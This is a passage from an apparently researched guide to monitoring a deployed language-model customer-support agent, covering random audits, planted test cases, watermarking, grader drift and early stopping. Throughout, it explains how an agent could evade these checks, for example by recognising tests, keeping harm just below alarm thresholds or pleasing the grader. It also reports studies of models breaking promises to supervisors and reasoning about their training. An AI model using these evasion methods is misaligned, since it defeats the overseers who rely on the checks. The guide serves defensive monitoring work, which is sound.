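The assumption about motives is harder to defend for an AI agent. The owner in the model needs to know what the thief wants and how he discounts the future to interpret a fall in her holdings, and nobody can specify a language model's goals or discount rate. An equilibrium strategy is also a best response only to an opponent who plays the equilibrium too, so it doesn't limit the damage from an agent that behaves differently.

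Randomness can also help the thief. *The de Finetti problem with unknown competition* (Ekström, Milazzo and Olofsson, 2022) analyzes a later game in which a possible thief can take everything that remains in one move. The owner withdraws money gradually, and the thief strikes at a random time so that she can't rule him out because nothing has happened yet. As long as the probability she assigns to a thief existing is below a certain boundary, the threat costs her that same share of the account's value, so a 10% chance of a thief costs her 10%.

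The support team can use random stopping without the rest of the model. Suppose an agent managed to hold the staff's running total at four. Like a zero-alarm attack, it would never set off the alarm at five. If the staff also investigated with a 2% chance on any day when the total stood at three or four, they would investigate such an agent after 50 days on average. A normal agent's total is three or four on about 1% of days, so the extra rule would add only about one false investigation every 5,000 days.

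### A private signal

The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant in 2010, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it spun the centrifuges fast enough to tear them apart. The plant therefore appeared normal to both the alarm software and the operators.

*Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) develops a general defence against false readings of this kind. The controller adds a small random signal to its own commands and keeps the values secret. The signal affects the plant, so accurate measurements must reflect it. Earlier researchers had used the idea against replayed recordings, and *Dynamic Watermarking* extends it to sensors that can report arbitrary values.

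In their simplest system, a controller tries to hold one quantity x steady, such as a temperature:

next x = a·x + k·u + w

Here u is the controller's command, a and k are known constants, and w is normally distributed noise with variance σ_w². The controller can't observe x directly, so it uses a sensor reading z, which may be falsified. It applies a rule g that everyone knows, so u = g(z).

Without a secret signal, no detector can catch a careful liar. The sensor knows its own readings and the rule, so it can predict every command. It can then ignore the real temperature and simulate a false one:

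next z = a·z + k·g(z) + w′

where w′ is invented noise with the same distribution as w. These readings look exactly like those of a healthy system, so more data won't help. Meanwhile, the real temperature can go anywhere.

With the private signal e, the command becomes u = g(z) + e. The sensor may know the distribution of e, including its variance σ_e², but not the values. To check a reading, the controller computes the part that its rule doesn't explain:

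R = next z − a·z − k·g(z)

If the sensor is honest, R = k·e + w. The controller therefore runs two tests on long-run averages:

- The average of R² should be k²σ_e² + σ_w².
- The average of (R − k·e)² should be σ_w².

Suppose k and both variances are 1, so the correct averages are 2 and 1. A sensor that simulates readings with invented noise of variance 1 produces averages of 1 and 2 and fails both tests. If it raises the variance of its noise to 2, it passes the test on R², but the other average rises to 3.

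A more capable sensor could measure the real temperature and calculate the sum e + w, but not how much of the sum was signal. To pass both tests, R must have a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with e. If the sensor reports α times the sum plus some noise of its own, the covariance with e is α, so α must be 1. The sum alone already has a variance of 2, so the added noise must be zero and the sensor must report the true sum to pass.

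Satchidanandan and Kumar prove this in general. Let v be the distortion that the sensor adds, so that R = k·e + w + v. If the readings pass both tests, then

average of v² → 0

as the number of readings grows. The tests force v to be uncorrelated with e. Since the sensor can't separate e from w, v must be uncorrelated with w as well, and any lasting distortion would then raise the variance above its correct value. If the system is stable without control (a is between −1 and 1), the average squared gap between the reported and true temperatures also goes to zero.

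The theorem rules out a distortion that continues at a fixed size, but a zero long-run average still allows some false readings. A single enormous false reading could be disastrous, yet it has no effect on an average over infinitely many readings. A distortion that shrinks toward zero also leaves that average unchanged, even if its total effect grows without limit.

### The cost of the signal and the need for finite tests

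The signal disturbs the system it protects. If its effect has a tenth of the noise's variance, the temperature's variance rises by 10%. With normally distributed noise, the signal can be arbitrarily weak, but a weaker signal makes detection slower. For other kinds of noise, Satchidanandan and Kumar's proof requires the signal's effect to have the same distribution as the noise, which doubles the variance.

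A real controller also can't wait for infinitely many readings. It can't use CUSUM directly, because nobody knows what distribution an attacker's readings will follow. An attacker may behave well for a long time first, so the controller can never declare a sensor permanently safe. Satchidanandan and Kumar suggest testing the readings in short windows, since a brief attack would disappear in a long average. In their simulation, a sensor attacked by estimating the true noise, removing that estimate and adding fresh noise. The test statistic began to rise around the time the attack started.

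In *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019), Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues warn that tests derived from infinite averages don't properly control false alarms when a controller must act on limited data. They study a vehicle with an accurate sensor that an attacker can reach and a less accurate one that is safe. When a test fails, the vehicle switches to the safe sensor.

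The alarm threshold shrinks roughly like √(log N / N) after N readings. If the noise is bounded, this slow decline guarantees only finitely many false alarms, however long the vehicle runs. But an attack whose total size stays below some fixed limit also triggers only finitely many alarms. The test averages over all readings since the start, so an attack that begins late takes longer to detect.

### What carries over to an AI agent

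Dynamic watermarking works even if the sensor has full details of the tests, because only the signal's values need to be secret. The support team can likewise announce that it checks 2% of answers at random and sends some invented requests, as long as the agent can't identify which answers are checked or which requests are invented.

The equation doesn't carry over to language models. The controller can compute exactly how honest readings should respond to the signal because a and k are known. Nobody has an equation for how a language model should respond to a change in its input, and without one there is no theorem about how much misbehaviour can remain.

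Staff can still create test cases where they know the right response. Suppose the agent reports how many complaints it receives each day, normally about 50. Staff could add between 0 and 20 invented complaints a day, with a computer choosing the number at random. The reported total should rise by one for each invented complaint if the agent is honest, but by only 0.7 if it leaves out 30% of complaints. After about 100 days, staff could measure this increase to within about 0.12, so they would probably notice the shortfall.

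However, an agent that recognised the invented complaints could count all of them and leave out only real ones. The sensor can't pick out the signal in this way, because the plant mixes it with the noise before the sensor measures the result. Complaints arrive separately, so the method works only if the invented ones look real.

### Random review

Staff can avoid this problem by checking answers to real requests, because the agent then has no invented requests to recognise. They should draw the sample after the agent has answered, so that it cannot discover the selection beforehand. If staff read 100 of 5,000 answers, they have a 2% chance of seeing any particular harmful one. Their chance of having read at least one is 51% after 35 harmful answers and 95% after 149.

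The timing of larger audits should be unpredictable too. If the staff audit the agent's full records on the first of every month, the agent has to behave well for only one day in about 30. Giving each day a 1 in 30 chance of an audit requires about as many audits, but the agent can't rule one out on any day. However, about one in 20 gaps between audits will be longer than 88 days. A maximum gap would prevent this, but an agent that noticed earlier audits could then predict the next one as the deadline approached.

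Some requests can have a higher chance of review than others. If 200 of the day's requests involve large refunds, staff could read 40 of those and 60 of the other 4,800. They would then have a 20% chance of catching an improper large refund, instead of the 2% chance they would have if every request were equally likely to be reviewed. To estimate the overall error rate, they would count each reviewed large-refund request 5 times and each of the other reviewed requests 80 times.

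Random review doesn't stop an agent from doing slightly more harm everywhere, as in the damage table. It is also likely to miss rare failures. If the agent does something disastrous once in a million answers, it will do so almost twice a year, but the staff's sample has less than a 4% chance of including a case each year. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about OpenAI's much larger samples. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear among 1 million.

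### Cases with known answers

Staff can look for rare failures by creating the situations where they might occur. They also know the facts of a case they invented, whereas someone reading a real conversation may not notice that a booking confirmation is false.

Suppose the booking tool fails on one request in 1,000, or five times a day, and the agent hides 30% of these failures by falsely confirming the booking. Staff who read a random 2% of answers would see about one failure every ten days, probably without realising it, and would need about 100 days to see ten. If they instead make the tool fail for ten invented customers, they have a 97% chance of catching at least one false confirmation.

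These figures assume that the agent treats invented customers like real ones. Recent evidence suggests that many models can often tell tests from real use, at least when asked. *EvalDetectBench* gave 12 models records of both and asked them to identify the tests. Their AUC, here the chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model tested did best. Newer models have since been released and may well do better.

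Direct questions show what a model can do rather than what it does unprompted, and the benchmark's records of real use came from public sources that may not match a company's own traffic. Further evidence comes from *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open models. For every model, the classifier separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7.

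An agent could seriously weaken planted cases even if it recognized them imperfectly. Suppose it distinguishes tests from real requests with an AUC of 0.89, and its scores for the two follow normal distributions with equal spread. It could set a cut-off that classified 54% of real requests as real, but only 5% of tests. If it misbehaved only on requests it classified as real, it would misbehave about 11 times as often on real requests as in tests. With an AUC of 0.76, the ratio would still be about 5.

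### Making invented cases look real

Conventional tests are often easy to tell from real conversations. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, to classify complete records, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

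They then built test cases from real traffic by keeping the start of a real conversation and having the model write the next reply. On three measures of test awareness, the rates for these cases were within 2.6 times those for real use. The support team could similarly take an old request, remove personal details and change one fact so that the team knows the right answer. If the agent uses tools, their responses must be realistic too. Williams and colleagues found that another model could tell simulated tool sessions from real ones most of the time, but did no better than chance once the simulator had access to the original session, the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

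Some tasks will seem suspicious however carefully staff write them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. The support agent could likewise suspect a request that gives it access to the company's master password. Staff should therefore expect planted cases to work less well for extreme harms than for everyday ones.

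Telling the model that it is in real use doesn't solve this. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still put the probability that they were being tested at 15% to 55%. Such doubt could help the staff if it also makes an agent careful with real customers, but a model may take more risks if it thinks its actions have no real consequences. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had told models they were in a simulation when they were in fact connected to the open internet.

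Staff can check how realistic their planted cases are by comparing how often the agent mentions a test in planted and real conversations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for safety tests of a language model called Beam. It found similar rates in real use and in all but one group of tests, but cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

A comparison of error rates doesn't depend on what the agent mentions. Staff can match planted cases with similar real requests from the random sample and grade both the same way. Suppose the agent makes ordinary errors on 1% of both, and gives harmful answers to 3% of the requests it classifies as real. With an AUC of 0.89 and the cut-off described earlier, the agent would give about 26 faulty answers to 1,000 real requests (10 ordinary errors and 16 harmful answers) and about 12 to 1,000 planted ones (10 ordinary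 errors and one or two harmful answers). A gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 50.

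## Monitor a language-model agent

So far, the staff have mostly counted the harmful answers they found by reading 100 answers a day. A language-model agent also produces notes, tool calls and records of its reasoning, which a program can measure without anyone reading them. Some of this material later becomes input to the agent, so one error can cause others.

### How output returns as input

The support agent's output can return by at least six paths, on very different time scales:

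| Path | Typical time scale | Example | What staff can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Seconds to minutes | The agent repeats a wrong refund rule from its own earlier answer | Share of errors that repeat an earlier one |
| Memory between conversations | Hours to months | It notes that a customer is "always entitled to refunds" | Number of new notes, and share that are wrong |
| Files and tool results | Seconds to days | It marks a fault as fixed, then reads that record | Mismatches between records and events |
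| Retrieved documents | Days to weeks | Its answers end up in the help pages it searches | Share of retrieved text that it wrote |
| Users who adapt | Days to months | Customers learn which wording gets a refund | Repeat contacts and request types, compared with a holdout |
| Later training | Weeks to months | The next version learns from this one's conversations | Error rate of each version on the same cases |

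Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out in *Recursive Governance* that an agent's input may also include the output of other agents. The provider can also change the underlying model at any time, so an agent that passed every test may later run on a different model.

A simple calculation shows how much these paths can matter. Suppose 0.6% of the agent's answers contain a new error, and each error leads to m further errors on average, through the agent's notes and earlier answers. Those errors cause errors too, so the total rate is

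0.6% × (1 + m + m² + …) = 0.6% / (1 − m)

With m = 0.4, the error rate is the baseline 1%. If the company gives the agent a longer memory and m rises to 0.8, the rate rises to 3%, even though the agent makes new errors no more often than before. Deleting the incorrect notes from its memory would help, but going back to last month's model wouldn't. If m reaches 1, errors keep accumulating until something else stops them.

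To estimate m, the staff need to know where each piece of the agent's input came from. The software can label each piece as written by a customer, an employee, the agent or someone else. When the staff find an error, they can check whether the wrong claim was already in the input and who put it there.

Later training, the slowest path, can lead to bio-creep, the gradual decline that repeated updates can also cause in diagnostic software. If each monthly update is trained on the previous version's conversations and makes 10% more errors than that version, the error rate rises from 1% to 3.1% in a year.

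### From text to a number

A change detector needs numbers, and an agent produces text. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, sets out a general scheme for getting from one to the other:

1. The monitor records each completed interaction as X = (P, R, U). P is the prompt with all its context, R is the response, and U is any feedback from the user, a tool or the environment.
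2. A scoring rule φ turns the interaction, together with the history before it, into a number S.
3. The monitor combines the scores so far into a statistic W and raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b.

The earlier detectors fit this scheme. For the support team, S is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for an acceptable one, and W is the running total. Feedback enters through P, which can depend on every earlier interaction. Xie therefore suggests looking for a change in the distribution of the score given the past, and allowing that distribution to keep changing after the change point. The article is a proposal and has no experiments.

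Xie also argues for scoring whole interactions instead of single replies. Scoring each conversation once prevents an error repeated within it from setting off a false alarm. Suppose the staff read 20 complete conversations a day, each with five answers, instead of 100 answers from different conversations. If 1% of conversations start with a harmful error that the agent repeats in every answer, the overall error rate is still 1%. But each bad conversation adds five errors, and 18% of days include at least one such conversation. If every answer were scored separately, the rule of five errors in a day would give a false alarm every 5.5 days instead of every 291.

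The score can come from several sources. Labels from staff are the most direct measure of harm, but they are expensive. A grading model, or grader, is a second language model that scores the agent's answers, and it can read all 5,000 a day. Suppose it flags 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones. It would flag about 139 answers on a normal day and 217 after the rate of harmful answers jumps to 3%. The difference is nearly seven times the daily random variation, so the staff would notice within a day.

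Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that an agent's reasoning can change while its outputs look the same. They propose embedding the agent's written reasoning and measuring how far it moves from approved examples. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For their highest-risk agents, they ask for at least 500 examples.

A monitor that compares embeddings can raise false alarms if its alarm limit is set with samples of a different size from those it compares in use. One common method splits the approved examples into halves and bases the limit on the distance between them. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation of 17 agents, this method flagged about 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest-risk group. This happens because averages of small samples vary more than averages of large ones. If each half has 250 examples and the monitor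 later compares batches of 50 with all 500, the typical distance is 1.7 times as large even when nothing has changed. In one dimension, a limit meant to flag 5% of batches would flag 24%. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and the random differences add up, so nearly every batch could exceed the limit. Narayanan and Nagaraj removed the problem by setting the limit with samples drawn the same way as in live monitoring.

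Even with a correct limit, the distance between embeddings doesn't measure how harmful a change is. A polite new greeting might move the embeddings further than a false booking confirmation, because the false confirmation reads almost exactly like a true one.

### When the grader changes

The scoring rule φ can also change over time. If the provider updates the grader and it starts to flag 3.6% of acceptable answers instead of 2%, the daily number of flags rises from 139 to 218, even though the agent's rate of harmful answers is still 1%. That increase looks like a tripling of harm. The opposite error, missing a real increase in harm, is worse. If the agent's rate rises to 3% while the share of harmful answers that the grader flags falls from 80% to 28%, the count stays at 139.

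*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes a change in the agent from a change in its grader by using anchors, a fixed set of old cases that people have already scored. The current grader keeps re-scoring the anchors. The agent's new answers can't affect these cases, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores changes, the grader has changed.

The design has two monitors. The first looks for a fall in the agent's quality. A weaker grader scores every answer, and a stronger one scores a sample (30% in the tests). The monitor runs a separate bet against the baseline for each combination of topic and quality measure, because an overall average can hide a problem in one topic. In one test, a pooled monitor never detected a mild decline in a single topic.

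The second monitor covers the anchors. After every fifth item in the stream, it picks one of 200 anchors at random and has the strong grader score it again. It then computes

g = (grader's score − human score + 1) / 2

Scores run from 0 to 1, so g does too, and it is 0.5 when the grader and the human agree. For each of the five quality measures, the monitor places one bet that g will be above its starting average, in case the grader has become more lenient, and another that it will be below, for a total of ten bets. Each bet starts at $1, and the monitor raises an alarm when any of them reaches $100. If the grader hasn't changed, each bet has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

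If the anchor alarm sounds first, or within W items after the quality alarm, the monitor attributes the change to the grader. If only the quality alarm has sounded by the end of those W items, the monitor attributes the change to the agent.

### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the method on two public datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (answers from AI assistants) and TL;DR (summaries). Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with any change at item 300, and Li ran 60 streams per condition. In the subtlest test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, which raised average scores by at most 0.07. Li compared the anchor bets with two older methods on the same data. The first figure in each cell is for HelpSteer2 and the second for TL;DR:

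| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | Detected the lenient grader | Median delay, in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor bets (an e-process) | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 498 / 555 |
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 130 / 168 |
| Calibrated Page-Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 555 / 550 |

The rolling z-test, which Li describes as the industry's default, compares a recent average with the baseline after each new score. A single comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the test repeats it hundreds of times, so false alarms are likely and its short detection delays mean little. Page-Hinkley, a method closely related to CUSUM, kept false alarms low with a threshold that Li set using 60 unchanged streams, but it usually missed the subtle change.

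Larger changes were easier to detect. When Li told the original grader to score more strictly, the anchor bets raised the alarm after a median of 370 items on HelpSteer2 and 205 on TL;DR. Detecting an artificial drop of 0.25 in the scores took 120 items on HelpSteer2 and 140 on TL;DR.

At 5,000 answers a day, a delay of 498 items is about two and a half hours. The support team would need 1,000 extra grader calls a day, but its staff would have to label the 200 anchors only once, which would take two days at their usual reading rate. Using fewer anchors saves little work and makes the method much less likely to detect a change. With 50 anchors and one check per 20 items, it detected the lenient grader in only 7% of streams.

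Too few anchors also lead to wrong verdicts. A stricter grader lowers the scores of the agent's answers too, so both monitors move towards an alarm and the verdict depends on which one raises it first. With the sparse anchors and the artificial drop, the method wrongly attributed the change to the agent in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 58 of 60 TL;DR streams where only the grader had changed. With the full set of anchors, it made this error in no HelpSteer2 streams and five TL;DR streams.

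Waiting longer for the anchors is a cheap remedy. These are the wrong verdicts after the real change to stricter scoring, in 120 streams per dataset. In half of the streams the agent had got worse as well:

| Wait after the quality alarm (W) | HelpSteer2: agent blamed | TL;DR: agent blamed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 | 5 |
| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

For the support team, 300 items is less than an hour and a half.

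If only the agent has changed, the method is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of attributing the change to the grader, whatever W is. The proofs give no fixed limit on the reverse error, where a changed grader makes the agent look worse, although Li's conclusion presents the guarantee as a limit on that error. The streams with sparse anchors show how often it can happen.

When both the agent and the grader have changed, the method reports only the change in the grader. This could happen regularly if they run on the same underlying model, because one update would change both. When the method reports a change in the grader, the staff should therefore read a sample of new answers themselves before concluding that the agent is fine.

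The short streams also make the method look better than it is. After a year of normal behavior, detection could take days instead of hours, unless the monitor regularly starts new bets, as Shin and colleagues' e-detectors do.

Li acknowledges that anchors go out of date. If the company changes its refund policy, the old human scores will reward the wrong answers, so the staff need to label the anchors again. The anchors also can't show whether the agent has learned to write answers that the grader wrongly likes. The grader would score the old cases exactly as before while its scores for new answers became too high. To detect this, the staff can also compare their own labels with the grader's on the random sample:

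| Grader–staff gap on the anchors | Grader–staff gap on new answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | The grader still works, so a fall in its scores is probably real |
| Changes | Changes | The grader has changed |
| Steady | Changes | The new answers differ in a way that the grader misjudges |

The last row doesn't prove that the agent is exploiting the grader. A new product could also lead to questions that the grader handles badly.

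### Testing before the agent finishes

These monitors compare many finished answers, but in a task with many steps, such as tracing a lost parcel through several databases, the company might want to stop a single failing run before it finishes. E-valuator, by Sadhuka and colleagues, uses a grader's score after each step to test whether the run will succeed.

The test uses the likelihood ratio of the scores so far, for a failing run against a successful one. E-valuator estimates it by training a simple classifier for each step on past runs with known outcomes. If the classifier gives a chance of success g, and a share π of all runs succeed, then

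M = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

Suppose 80% of runs succeed. If the scores after three steps lower the chance of success to 50%, M is 1 × 4 = 4. If the chance falls to 20%, M is 4 × 4 = 16.

If the ratios were exact, stopping a run when M reaches 10 would stop at most 10% of successful runs, by Ville's inequality. Estimated ratios don't have this guarantee, so E-valuator sets its threshold with a separate set of past runs. It finds the highest M in each successful run and picks a threshold that few of these values exceeded, with a margin for sample size. For a 10% limit and the settings in the paper, it needs at least 49 successful runs. With fewer, it never raises an alarm. In the experiments, a few hundred runs were enough for good results.

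The guarantee holds however poor the grader is and however the scores within a run depend on each other, as long as past runs still represent new ones.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics and general questions, with three agents built on models that are now old. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, they allowed it to stop up to 40% of successful runs:

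| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's raw score | 60% | 84% |
| Grader's score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Stopping early also saved computation. On a set of competition mathematics problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy with 84% of the tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The raw score and its two calibrated versions needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

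A limit of 40% would be far too loose for the support agent. With the HotpotQA rates, E-valuator would stop 39 of the 50 harmful runs each day, along with about 1,500 good ones. Even a 10% limit would let it stop nearly 500 good runs a day. The method therefore suits a response that does little harm to a good run, such as passing the request to a person. It also acts too late to prevent harm in the first step.

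If an agent's output earns the same scores from the grader when it fails as when it succeeds, M stays near 1 and the test can't detect the failures. The false-alarm guarantee still holds.

### Evidence that models consider their graders

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model whose goal is honesty and a model whose goal is a high score behave alike as long as the grader rewards honesty, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards.

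Researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

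Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, though breaking the promise would let it complete its coding task. The models were unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, an older model, from a training run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
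|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at about the higher rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader favoured honesty changed its behaviour much more than learning that the grader favoured finished tasks.

A model can also respond to a grader without mentioning it. In other tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out this behaviour, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. A monitor that searches an agent's written reasoning for words like "grader" would miss some of these cases.

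The result is suggestive but indirect evidence about deployed monitors. Højmark and colleagues define "grader" to include deployment monitors, but their documents described the grader used in training. They also limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, and a released model would have had safety training. If the finding carries over, an agent would behave well wherever it expected a check, so the staff's figures would make it look better than it behaves elsewhere.

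Some models also reason about the effects of their own training. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally did this in ordinary tests that didn't mention training. It reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely in later models, and took this into account when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reasoning about graders during training.

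OpenAI describes similar cases in *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*. In some, the model avoided behaviour that training might reinforce. In others, it considered that possibility and went ahead anyway, or asked the developers to leave its output out of the training data.

GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behaving well during training to preserve its goals and pursuing them later. If the company trains the support team's next agent on this one's conversations, the current agent could deliberately create feedback by choosing its answers partly for their effect on the next version.

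A model may also be wrong about what its developers reward. In a separate post on reasoning of this kind, OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises a safety test but wrongly concludes that it should follow every instruction. An agent that tries to satisfy a monitor might therefore behave worse than one that ignores the monitor.

These studies show models adjusting their behaviour to the grader they believe they have, and considering effects beyond the current task. Both abilities would help a model keep its harm just low enough to delay an alarm, but none of the studies shows a model doing that. The covert rise from 1% to 1.07% wouldn't require the agent's separate conversations to coordinate, because each answer would only need to be 0.07 percentage points more likely to be harmful. It is unclear whether a model could keep to such a small increase. Misbehaving only on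 days when the staff's running total is at zero would be harder, because the conversations would have to share information about the total. They could do that only through common memory, files or outside services, so the staff should check those for notes about monitoring.

### What the agent can and can't influence

An agent that wants to look good will find some measurements much easier to change than others:

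| Measurement | How the agent could influence it |
|---|---|
| Number and type of requests | By solving problems, or by leaving them unsolved |
| Customer ratings and complaints | By pleasing customers, or by mentioning the complaints form less often |
| Its written reasoning | By leaving things out |
| Embeddings of its answers | By keeping its usual wording while it changes the facts |
| The grader's scores for its answers | By writing what the grader favours |
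| Staff labels on a random sample | By making harm hard to notice |
| Requests from held-out customers | Only through spillover, such as shared help pages |
| The grader's scores for the anchors | Not at all, if it has no access to the anchors or the grader |
| Which answers the staff read | Not at all, if a computer draws them afterwards and the agent can't affect the draw |

The last two rows only protect the measurements of the agent's harm. The most useful addition is a record that the agent can't edit, such as the booking system's own log. Suppose again that the booking tool fails five times a day and the agent hides 30% of the failures. A program that compared every confirmation with the log would have an 83% chance of finding a false one on the first day. Staff who read a random 2% of answers would need about a month on average to find one.

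A log can settle only questions of fact, such as whether a booking exists or a refund went out, so staff still have to judge whether the agent's advice was sound. They can judge this better if they see the log, the customer's history and the agent's tool calls as well as the conversation the agent wrote.

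## Judge whether a monitoring plan is adequate

Even with good measurements, a company has to decide how much harm it will accept before an alarm. A reviewer therefore needs numbers as well as a description of the method. The table lists what to look for, using a plan in which staff check 100 of the support agent's 5,000 daily answers at random:

| What the plan should give | The support agent's plan | What the reviewer should ask |
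|---|---|---|
| Baseline | At most 1% of answers are harmful | How many checks support this figure? |
| False-alarm budget (γ) | 10,000 checks, or about 100 days | Can the team investigate three or four false alarms a year? |
| Smallest shift that matters | A rise to 2% | Who chose it, and why? |
| Delay at that shift | About 24 days | Does it come from a formula or a simulation? |
| Harm before the alarm | About 1,180 extra harmful answers | Would the company accept this? |
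| What the agent can see or influence | Its own answers, but not the sample or the running total | Could its memory or files reveal either? |
| Who acts on an alarm | A named manager who can restrict the agent | Who does this at weekends? |

The delay comes from the bet against the baseline. If the error rate rises to 2%, a bet tuned to that rate needs about 2,350 checks to detect the change, and the agent gives 50 extra harmful answers a day until then. If the rate rises to 5%, a bet tuned to 5% needs only 223 checks, or 2.2 days, and the agent gives about 450 extra harmful answers in total. The smaller rise does more damage because it takes longer to detect, so a reviewer who sees only the delay for a large rise will overrate the plan.

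The 24 days is a conservative estimate because it is based on a single bet placed at the moment of the change. The monitor adds up the bets from every check, so the average delay for a rise to 2% is about 8 days. A simulation of the actual alarm rule would show this.

Other assumptions make the plan look too good. Even after 10,000 checks before deployment, the normal rate could be 1.2%. By the same cautious formula, a test against that rate takes 41 days to detect a rise to 2%, and the extra errors increase to about 2,050. If staff recognise only half of the harmful answers they read, they see a rise from 0.5% to 1%, which takes 47 days to detect.

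The false-alarm budget also needs checking. At the earlier guesses of $5,000 per false alarm and $20 per harmful answer, allowing one false alarm every 100 days costs about $18,000 a year. Allowing one every 700 days would cut that to $2,600 but delay detection by five days, which costs $5,000 if the error rate rises to 2% once a year. The 100-day budget makes sense only if the company can investigate alarms for less money or is worried about evasion, since an evading agent can do more damage under a longer budget.

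### More checks or fewer requests

The harm before an alarm is a simple product:

extra errors = rise in the error rate × requests per check × checks needed

For the rise to 5%, that is 0.04 × 50 × 223, or about 450. The company can reduce the middle term by checking more answers or by giving the agent fewer requests. These are the results if false alarms stay at one in 100 days:

| Checks a day | Requests a day | Rise to 5% | Rise to 2% |
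|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 2.2 days, 450 extra errors | 24 days, 1,180 extra errors |
| 200 | 5,000 | 1.2 days, 240 extra errors | 13 days, 630 extra errors |
| 100 | 2,500 | 2.2 days, 220 extra errors | 24 days, 590 extra errors |
| 100 | 500 | 2.2 days, 45 extra errors | 24 days, 120 extra errors |

Doubling the checks doesn't quite halve the delay, because the budget of 100 days now contains 20,000 checks and the threshold has to rise.

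Extra checks usually take less staff time than limiting the agent's volume. At three minutes each, another 100 checks a day take five hours, whereas halving the volume leaves people to answer 2,500 requests. But a volume limit also reduces harm that the staff fail to recognise, which extra checks don't. It is most useful for a new version of the agent, which could start with 500 requests a day while the staff learn how it behaves.

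### When labels arrive late

The audit depends on staff being able to judge an answer on the day they read it, which isn't always possible. Customers may take days or weeks to report card fraud, and some medical outcomes aren't known for years. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* calls the wait for correct labels the blind period.

Suppose the support agent's errors are discovered only when customers dispute a charge 30 days later. The rise to 5% then takes 32 days to detect and causes about 6,450 extra errors instead of 450. More checks barely help, because about 6,000 of those errors happen before the first useful label arrives.

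During the blind period, a company can monitor a proxy, a quantity that is available sooner and tends to move with the error rate. The paper describes seven kinds. The last column applies them to the support agent:

| Proxy | What it can miss | How the agent could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the model's scores | Changes that leave the scores alone | By producing the usual scores for worse answers |
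| Distribution of the inputs | Worse answers to the same requests | By driving some customers away |
| The model's uncertainty | Confident mistakes | By sounding more certain |
| Disagreement with other models | Mistakes that all the models make | By writing answers that the others later learn from |
| Complaints and staff overrides | Harm that nobody has noticed yet | By mentioning the complaints form less often |
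| The outcomes that arrive first | Changes in how fast people report problems | By asking customers to wait |
| Approximate labels from rules or other data | Harm that the rules don't cover | By learning what the rules look for |

An agent can distort an estimate through ordinary behavior, even if it has no intention of hiding anything. If 40% of disputes normally arrive within a week, you would estimate an eventual total of 50 from 20 disputes in the first week. An agent that tells customers to allow two weeks for a refund delays those disputes and makes the estimate too low.

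No combination of unlabelled proxies can detect a change in outcomes that leaves the inputs and the model's confidence unchanged. The paper tested three of its seven proxies on 590,540 online card transactions with artificial changes. These proxies detected changes in the inputs in every monitoring window but never detected a change in the outcomes alone.

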